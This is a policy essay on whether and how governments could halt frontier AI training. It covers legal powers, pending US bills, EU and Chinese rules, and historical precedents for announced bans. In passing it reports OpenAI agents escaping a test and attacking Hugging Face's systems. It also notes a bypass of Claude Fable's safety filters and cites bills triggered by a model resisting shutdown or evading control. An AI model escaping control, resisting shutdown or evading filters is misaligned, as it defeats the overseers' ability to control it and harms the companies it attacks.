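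The dates are consistent with Musk signing the letter sincerely or out of self-interest, because it suited him either way. His silence about his new company, xAI, counts against him, since other signatories could not take his interest into account. Asking for a lower limit, which would have stopped xAI as well, would have counted in his favour. Tens of thousands of other people also signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so Musk's motives are weak evidence about whether a pause was a good idea.

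*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, supports the general suspicion of followers. It models two companies whose capabilities can run ahead of safety research. In one of the model's main patterns of behaviour, the company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader gives up some of its lead by pausing, so a follower that asks it to pause is asking for something the follower would want anyway.

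Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His company could continue training under such a limit on release.

### Costs and earlier warnings

Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has given up to be cautious. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that Anthropic probably lost a large part of its lead by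 holding back the Mythos model from February to June.

Salop and Scheffman argue that a company may accept a cost if its rivals will pay more, so a cost alone does not refute the critics. But no law yet requires Anthropic's rivals to wait, so its delay has not raised their costs. The delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's support for legislation, if it was as costly as he says. Even so, the benefit to Anthropic's reputation could have justified the cost.

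Amodei's warnings are also older than his company. In 2016, while working at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents by pursuing the wrong goals. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a 2023 Vox article, reported that he and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first, and that they were giving control of its board to outsiders with a limited financial interest in its success. So Amodei did not invent the danger to sell shares in 2026, but he could still have chosen the one of several ways to reduce it that suited Anthropic.

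The Fudan researchers point out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter and that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause only when its valuation had peaked. Yet in March 2023 Anthropic was a small company whose models trailed GPT-4. Like Musk, it would have gained from a halt that applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. If Amodei had been looking for a commercial advantage, he would have had more reason to sign than most of the people who did.

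Like Anthropic, Sacks has a stake in regulation. Gizmodo points out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, some of which regulation could hurt. Having a stake doesn't make Sacks wrong about Anthropic or Amodei wrong about AI.

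## Whether governments have the legal power to order a halt

Most AI law applies only once a company releases a model, so a government that announces a cutoff date for training may lack the legal power to enforce it. American officials have already forced a company to take two models off the market, but no federal statute clearly allows them to stop the same company from training another. The European Commission's new powers have much the same gap. China's government could almost certainly halt training by its own companies, though mainly because no Chinese court would block the order.

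### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable had filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the filters.

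Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company complied, but objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same.

The directive lasted 18 days. Officials loosened the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June, and the Commerce Department revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. *The Law of Stop* reports that by then Anthropic had trained a classifier, an extra program that screens requests, to block the bypass.

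The government has not published the directive or explained its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China. Just Security calls the directive unprecedented in breadth because it covered models that had been free of export restrictions and applied to foreigners living in the United States.

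The episode shows that the government can take a leading model off the market within hours by sending one letter, even when the company disputes the reasons. It is much weaker evidence that the government can halt training. As Anthropic describes the directive, it restricted who could use two finished models and left the company free to train others. Anthropic had to train a new classifier to get the models back. The ban on foreign employees using the models might have slowed research if it had lasted, since laboratories use their best models to write code, but American staff could have continued working.

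The complete shutdown was also partly an accident, because Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider such checks, which would reduce the number of customers they would have to cut off under the next directive. Customers knew at once that Fable was gone, but confirming that a training run had stopped would require inspectors.

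OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month, under protest, because the government asked it to. The request rested on voluntary agreements, so the company could have refused.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, relies on voluntary review of frontier models. The section on that review states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The order's firmest provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a power to punish them afterwards. Rewriting the order would not create a power to halt training, because a president cannot use an executive order to give an agency powers that Congress has withheld.

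The White House Accord has even less legal force. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody could enforce it in court. It also sets no limit on how fast the companies may train, so a laboratory could start its largest training run while fully complying with it.

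### Using older laws to stop training

In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the authority to do so. A president who ordered laboratories to stop training would therefore need a statute that authorized the order. Three statutes are plausible candidates, though Congress passed all of them for other purposes.

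Export-control law governs what leaves the country and what foreigners may receive inside it. If American employees train a model on American chips in Texas, they export nothing. Commerce could require a licence before any foreign employee worked with the weights or the training code, which would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers but not close it. More boldly, Commerce could send another "inform" letter, this time claiming that the next model needs a licence because it could help people make biological weapons. The laboratory would find this hard to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the ordinary rules for court review of agencies. It would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The second argument looks fairly strong, because training a commercial model is very different from working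 on a weapons programme.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency can prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. But the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. Competition with Chinese laboratories might qualify, although it would be an odd reason to stop American ones. The act fits a training run on chips rented from a foreign owner better than one on chips the laboratory owns. It also limits the president's power to restrict the exchange of information, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, holding that it does not authorise tariffs. That ruling matters less here, because the act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions.

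The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and to allocate scarce materials and facilities. In 2023, President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to require companies to report large training runs. In theory, a president could allocate so many chips to defence work that too few remained for frontier training. But the act is meant to increase production for defence, and a court would be suspicious if the allocated chips then sat idle. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they are a poor basis for a cutoff date several years away.

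Section 708 of that act could help with the antitrust problem. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Covering an agreement to train more slowly would require a very broad reading of the section, but it may be the closest existing law has to the waiver Amodei wants.

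A halt under any of these laws would also face the objection that the Supreme Court has recently required clear authority from Congress for government decisions of great economic and political importance. In 2021, for example, the Court ended a national moratorium on evictions because an old public health law did not clearly authorise it. A training halt would affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Judges often defer to presidents on national security, so a laboratory could not be sure of winning, and it might not get a ruling in time to matter. No court appears to have ruled on the June directive before it ended. Existing law may therefore be good enough for a surprise halt of a few weeks, but it is much less suitable for an announced cutoff date, because laboratories could use all the time before that date to challenge it in court.

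### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

*The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem sound like an engineering one. A switch is useful only if the law establishes who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it could restart.

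He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible but did not happen, the technical ability to stop the system was usually what was missing for AI agents, and legal authority was usually what was missing for economic and social harms. These results concern harmful incidents, not training runs, so they bear only indirectly on a halt. But a laboratory can already end its own training runs whenever it likes, which suggests that legal authority would also be the main thing missing for a halt.

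Two bipartisan federal bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would grant some of that authority.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the stronger one for this purpose because it expressly covers development. The secretary of commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to harm above the same threshold as in Anthropic's leaked draft (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts (such as a cyberattack) without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The secretary could act first and defend the order later, whereas Anthropic's draft would have made the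 Commerce Department ask a judge first.

A provisional order would come first and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. The secretary could then issue a 90-day final order and renew it for 90 days at a time, with a new written finding for each renewal. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would remain in force unless the judge suspended it. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

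These rules are sensible for an emergency but would make a long halt difficult. A two-year halt would require at least seven renewals after the first final order. The secretary would also need separate findings for each laboratory, and would have to lift an order as soon as the danger had passed. An order would extend to later models trained substantially on the outputs of the suspended one, which would help prevent the laboratory from training a copy. It would not automatically cover an unrelated model the same laboratory trained from scratch.

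The definitions could also cause problems. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a laboratory might argue that a half-finished model does not yet count. The sponsors evidently meant to include unfinished runs, since a "frontier developer" can be a company that has only started one, but a laboratory could still sue over the wording. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but unlike the regulators in the MIRI treaty, they could not lower it as training methods improved.

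The act would also let federal officials, including the president, limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. This would prevent the government from repeating the June directive on that ground. A directive justified on another ground, such as keeping a model from foreign rivals, might still be lawful.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mostly covers models already in use. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the government would not have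 its own switch.

The bill's list of actions does not mention training. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might claim that a proportionate response included stopping a training run. But the bill covers only companies that offer the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which excludes a model still in training because it has no customers or revenue.

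The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which sponsors of AI bills have cited as a reason for new rules. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. Lawyers could dispute whether attacking a real company's systems still counts as part of the test. The bill may have this gap because its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

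A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying it would cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion a year is about $96 million a day, so a company of that size could pay for a while. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could act quickly enough for such orders to help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the official standard and then stop trying to do better.

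| Power | Does it reach training? | What officials must find | How long an order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as in June 2026 | Doubtful | Probably a link to weapons of mass destruction | No fixed limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | An imminent catastrophic risk from a particular company's model | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not expressly | That a serious incident has already happened | No fixed limit |

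Neither the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) nor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives record) appears to have become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills were still under consideration in mid-September, just before the House recessed until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

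### The European Union and China

The European Union has postponed some duties under its AI Act, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $1 billion. A company could challenge such a decision in the EU's courts.

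These powers mainly govern what a company may sell in Europe. Some of the act's rules also concern training. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends, and it must consider risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not stop a laboratory from training a model in Texas and using it only for its own research. The "stop button" in the act does not give the Commission that power either, since it is a feature that high-risk AI systems must have for the people who oversee them.

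Chinese AI rules also focus on services offered to the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and allow regulators to suspend services that break the rules. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

But the Chinese government doesn't need AI rules to stop a company, and a laboratory told to stop training would have little choice but to comply. The Data Security Law of 2021 provides for national-security reviews of data processing, which training involves, and makes their results final. Officials can also act without a specific law. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 they banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, and much of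 a large industry collapsed within months. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the internet regulator had told leading technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

This freedom makes a Chinese halt easier to order but harder to rely on. Schelling saw the right to be sued as a way to make promises believable. A Chinese laboratory that had stopped could not sue the government for quietly allowing a competitor to continue, and foreign governments would have no published ruling or court record to check.

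### What a statute would need

Congress could remove most of the doubt in American law by statute, because its constitutional power to regulate a national industry is broad. The statute would have to forbid the computation itself. If it defined training as any change to a model's weights, as the MIRI treaty does, and counted the model's total compute, it would cover continued training of a half-finished model and further reinforcement learning on an old one. It would also have to specify whether laboratories could keep using finished models for AI research.

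The ban should take effect on the date without any official having to find that a model is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could dispute at every renewal whether the risk was imminent. With a dated ban, a court would only have to decide whether the company had run the computation, which it could establish from chip records, electricity use and employee testimony. Inspectors would need access to this evidence well before the date.

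The statute would also have to deal with a president who did not want to enforce it. American courts generally leave decisions about enforcement to officials. Congress could write that the agency "shall" act, but somebody would still need the right to sue when it didn't. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A laboratory that had stopped training would have a better claim, because it could lose customers to a rival that carried on. If laboratories could sue one another, the halt would not depend entirely on the government's willingness to enforce it. But they might use such lawsuits to harass competitors, so judges would need the power to dismiss weak cases quickly.

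Daily fines might not be enough, since an illegally trained model could earn more than the fines. A stronger penalty would be to make the company delete the model's weights. The Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had to delete algorithms it had developed using customers' photographs.

Laboratories would probably claim that a halt took their property without compensation. The closest precedent favours the government. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the landowners' property. A permanent ban would be legally riskier, though the laboratories could still use their data centres for other work. They might also claim that training is a form of free speech, since some courts have treated computer code as speech. A content-neutral limit on compute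 would be easier to defend than a rule about what a model may output.

Courts also presume that American statutes apply only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. The ban would have to mention training that American companies do abroad, or those companies could move their largest runs to foreign data centres.

The Sanders bill contains several of these elements, but the length of its pause depends on a new department. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the department as Cabinet-level, so it would not be independent of the president. A statute with a cutoff date should depend on such a department as little as possible. If the compute limit existed only in regulations, an agency that was slow to write them could postpone the halt without anyone voting to cancel it. Congress would therefore have to put both the date and the limit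 in the statute itself.

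## Whether announced bans have kept their dates, and what firms did before them

Governments do not always keep the dates they write into statutes, though some rules with set dates have held for decades. In April 2024, Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner 270 days to sell the app's American business or lose access to the United States. The app stayed up after the deadline, and the sale closed a year late.

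The six cases in the table are not a random sample. Under the Montreal Protocol and the Acid Rain Program, governments kept their dates even though the affected industries had a lot to lose. The nuclear test moratorium involved rivals racing to develop a dangerous technology. In the TikTok case, the president was unwilling to enforce the statute. The AI Act is the only case about AI, and the pause on virus research is the closest to a safety pause on science.

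| Rule | Announced | Starting date | What backed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, end of CFC production in rich countries | 1987, tightened in 1990 and 1992 | 1 January 1996 | Treaty and trade restrictions | Largely held |
| US Acid Rain Program, first phase | November 1990 | 1 January 1995 | Statute, permits and automatic fines | Held |
| Nuclear test moratorium | August 1958 | 31 October 1958 | Matching declarations | Collapsed in September 1961 |
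| US funding pause on some virus research | October 2014 | Immediately | Control of federal grants | Lifted in December 2017 |
| Sale or ban of TikTok | April 2024 | 19 January 2025 | Statute and very large fines | President did not enforce it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | EU law and fines | Postponed by 16 months for most systems |

### Two dates that held

CFCs, chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main ones by the end of the century. They then tightened the schedule twice, so that rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1 January 1996.

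Companies had found substitutes by then. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and it gave poorer countries until 2010 to stop, along with money to help them switch. Russia missed the 1996 date and kept producing until 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

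Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few large producers. But a laboratory that stopped training could keep selling its existing models and would have no replacement product that gave it the same lead over its rivals. Secret training would also leave nothing in the atmosphere for scientists to measure. Even with atmospheric measurements, scientists took about six years to notice the illegal CFCs, whereas a training run can finish in months.

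The Acid Rain Program, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law on 15 November 1990, limited sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) describes how it worked. The program required 263 generating units at older, dirtier plants to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted from 1 January 1995, and extended the requirement to nearly all other sizeable units in 2000. Both phases began on time. Meters in the smokestacks recorded emissions, and a company that exceeded its allowances owed a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, without any official having to decide whether the breach was serious.

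Complying also became cheaper because railways cut their prices after deregulation, so plants in the Midwest could afford low-sulphur coal from the West. Power companies could keep generating electricity as long as they emitted less, whereas a halt would forbid frontier training. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a tradable limit on compute, which would slow training without stopping it.

### Three dates that did not hold

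On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The moratorium was to begin with talks on a permanent ban, which opened on 31 October. The three governments had no treaty or inspectors, yet they stopped testing for almost three years.

The talks meanwhile stalled over verification, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Experts had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but the governments could not agree on who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection when a tremor might have been a test. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States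 followed with underground tests two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The governments kept their promise not to test nuclear weapons for the year it covered, but the pause did not lead to a permanent ban. It ended suddenly because the weapons laboratories had stayed open and both militaries wanted to test. The Soviet Union also gained by moving first. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that Soviet tests greatly improved the country's warheads while President Kennedy was still waiting for American facilities to be ready for tests in the atmosphere. An AI laboratory that kept its chips, code and data ready during a pause could likewise restart well before a rival that had moved its staff to other work. The MIRI draft treaty is meant to prevent this by requiring a country to give up its larger chip clusters before it leaves.

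The three governments' next ban, in 1963, was more successful. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. The two superpowers never tested in the atmosphere again, but Burr and Montford note that underground testing became routine and helped both to keep developing weapons. Governments might similarly find it easiest to agree to ban the largest training runs, and laboratories would then put more effort into smaller runs and AI-assisted research.

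TikTok was a simpler case, since one company had to sell one business. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app after 19 January 2025 faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the maximum was about $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok briefly shut itself down. President Trump then took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended this reprieve repeatedly, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days and under strict conditions. A group of mostly American investors took control of the business in January 2026.

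The threat of fines probably helped bring about that sale, so the law was not a complete failure. But the fines constrained only the companies, not the president. A training halt would have one political advantage over a TikTok ban, because customers would keep the models they already used and lose nothing on the first day. But investors would notice the halt, and the president would notice if share prices fell.

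The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. National Law Review reports that the date for most of these duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

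The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance. The standards were late. Drafts on risk management and logging were still open for public comment in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. But European politicians also wanted to help business. Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* reports that the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna, whose country chaired the Council, called the change a step towards a "more competitive European Union".

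Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance well before they had to, while those that waited saved money. This will make the next European date less believable.

Legislators moved some dates but kept 2 August 2026 for most transparency duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The same regulation added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A simple prohibition can start without a set of technical standards. The same would be true of a numerical limit on training compute if inspectors already had a list of the chips.

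### A pause on virus research

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for deciding which of these experiments to fund. The National Institutes of Health lifted it more than three years later, in December 2017, when a new review procedure was ready.

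This is the best example of a pause that started quickly and then ended on the condition its makers had set. But the condition was only that the government write the review procedure it had promised, which it could do without making the experiments any safer. The pause in the Sanders bill would end similarly, once a new department had issued its rules.

The government also funded the research, so it could stop much of the work by withholding money, and it could exempt individual projects that seemed important for public health. It can't stop AI laboratories this way, because they raise their money from investors and customers.

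### What the kept dates had in common

Neither the size of the penalty nor the number of companies involved separated the dates that were kept from the others. The TikTok ban was not enforced on its date, even though it concerned one app and the app's business partners faced by far the largest fines, while the Acid Rain Program kept its date with plants across much of the country. Having few producers makes a rule easier to enforce, but the government must still want to enforce it.

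Both of the dates that were kept also survived a change of party in the White House. Bush set the 1995 date for power plants, and Bill Clinton kept it. By then the date was easier to keep because firms had used the time to prepare. Chemical companies had built factories for substitutes, and power companies had found cleaner coal or installed equipment to remove sulphur. Firms that had paid for these changes had a reason to want the rule enforced against competitors that had not.

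Advance notice of a training halt would probably make the halt harder to carry out, because laboratories would keep adding data centres and so raise the cost of stopping. Power plants could cut their sulphur emissions by switching to low-sulphur coal, but a laboratory that wants a more capable model has no comparable substitute for training.

Measurement also mattered. Officials could compare smokestack meter readings with a permit, and neither the company nor the government could easily dispute the readings. The Geneva negotiators never found an equivalent for underground explosions. Frontier training falls somewhere in between, because outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

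We cannot tell from six cases which of these features matters most, because the two successes had nearly all of them. But in terms of substitutes and rivalry, frontier training looks much more like nuclear testing than refrigeration.

### The green paradox

An announced ban can do harm before it takes effect, even if the government keeps to the date. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument about climate policy in 2008 and called the effect a "green paradox". If a coal mine owner learns that a law will reduce demand for coal in ten years, the coal he planned to sell after that date loses value, so he mines more of it now. If other owners do the same, the price of coal falls, customers burn more, and emissions rise in the years before the law begins.

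This happens only if mine owners believe the law will take effect and can increase production soon, and if their customers can use the extra coal. If the mines are already working at full capacity, or power plants already have all the fuel they need, the announcement will have little effect on emissions.

Di Maria and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical test, using the four years between the signing of the Acid Rain Program and its start. Using monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994, they compared plants covered by the program's first phase with other plants in the same states, most of which already faced limits on sulphur. If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper after the announcement, and the covered plants should have bought more of it and chosen coal with more sulphur before the program began.

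Only the first prediction clearly came true. Coal bought for immediate delivery, on the "spot" market, cost about 9 percent less in 1990–92 than in the previous three years. The covered plants did not buy more coal overall, and the spot coal they bought became cleaner. But plants that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market, instead of through long contracts, increased their purchases by roughly 14 to 17 percent compared with other covered plants.

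The price result is less secure than those on quantity and sulphur, for which the other plants show what would probably have happened without the programme. The price result compares one period with another, with no unaffected coal market as a control. Prices were also lowest in 1990, mostly before Bush signed the law. They may have fallen because he had proposed it in 1989, or for some other reason. In *Going Full Circle*, Di Maria and colleagues observe that most research on the green paradox is simplified theory that does not assess how much the effect matters for policy.

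Laboratories might rush to train models before a halt, even though power plants did not rush to burn extra coal. The plants had to generate only as much electricity as their customers wanted, and one that burned twice as much coal in 1994 could not have sold the surplus electricity in 1996. A laboratory could keep selling a finished model throughout a halt that exempted existing models.

Unlike Sinn's mine owner, who can sell next year's coal today, a laboratory cannot train a model on chips that have not been made yet. To rush, it would have to take chips away from its customers and smaller experiments, or rent them from somebody else. A model by Smulders and colleagues (2012), which Di Maria and colleagues mention, fits AI better. In it, firms that expect a future limit invest in more equipment beforehand, and pollution rises even though no mine owner is rushing to sell his coal.

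### Landowners, weapons laboratories and chip buyers

The best evidence of a rush comes from forests in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and the US Endangered Species Act prohibits damage to its habitat. An owner could legally cut his trees if his land had no woodpeckers, but he might lose that right if the birds moved in. One colony could cost him between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber.

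Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. They used the number of nearby woodpecker colonies to measure each owner's risk, and controlled for the age, type and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut in those six years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171.

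The difference was small for any one owner, but Lueck and Michael estimate that together owners cut between about 5,000 and 15,000 extra acres of mature pine, enough for 25 to 76 colonies if everything else had suited the birds. Only 84 colonies lived on private land in the Sandhills, the main woodpecker area, in the early 1980s. The study cannot show whether the law did more harm than good, because nobody knows how many trees it saved on land where the birds already lived. The effect was not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles.

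Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also finds that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found that forestry companies responded to the risk and other private owners did not. If that is right, large AI companies with planning departments would also respond quickly.

These owners faced a risk of regulation with no fixed date, and cutting early cost them little because commercial pines are ready for harvest at 30 to 35 years. A rushed training run would cost a laboratory much more. A public cutoff date, however, would threaten every laboratory at once, and each would know when its rivals had to finish.

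Responses can be much larger when officials announce a specific rule. In early 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months. Lueck and Michael take this figure from a newspaper report, so it is weaker evidence than their own data. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, also in North Carolina, started cutting down their mature pines after the Fish and Wildlife Service told residents in 2006 that it was mapping woodpecker habitat. Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for such rules, but its account agrees with the academic studies.

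Governments also rush to act before a ban. All three nuclear powers held last-minute tests in the ten weeks between Eisenhower's offer of a test moratorium and its start. The United States carried out 37 in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October 1958, trying to complete as much of its atmospheric programme as it could. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Countries kept what they had learned from the tests after testing stopped, just as a laboratory would keep a model it had finished training.

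The most relevant commercial example is China's buying of chips and chipmaking machines before export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared new American controls. Only about a fifth was due for delivery that year. The new controls arrived in October and covered the chips they had ordered, so a large part of the order came too late. Chinese buyers did better with machines, and their share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as Dutch export restrictions approached. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs, so fear of the restrictions may explain only part of the increase.

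A surge of this kind is a sign that firms believe the date. Laboratories that did not believe it would keep building data centres instead, and either response could speed up AI development before the cutoff, which is a problem for the government.

### How to leave less to gain by rushing

The Acid Rain Program based each plant's allowances on the fuel it had used in 1985–87, well before Bush proposed the law, so a company could not get more allowances by burning more coal in 1994. The Montreal Protocol measured its first cuts from 1986, the year before governments signed it. If a government slowed AI development by giving each laboratory a compute quota, it should likewise base the quotas on compute use from before anyone expected them. Otherwise laboratories would run their chips more to get larger quotas. Old baselines would be unfair to new companies, so the government might have to set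 some compute aside for them.

Short notice limits what people can do before a ban starts. The funding pause on virus research began the day it was announced, so scientists had no time to apply for new grants first. In October 2023, the US government gave companies 30 days before its new chip controls took effect, then told Nvidia within a week that the limits on its main AI chips applied immediately. Finance ministers often make tax changes start at midnight so that people can't act first. Ten weeks was long enough to rush nuclear tests because the weapons were ready. A laboratory probably couldn't plan and finish a large pretraining run in that time, but it could do more reinforcement learning on a model it already had.

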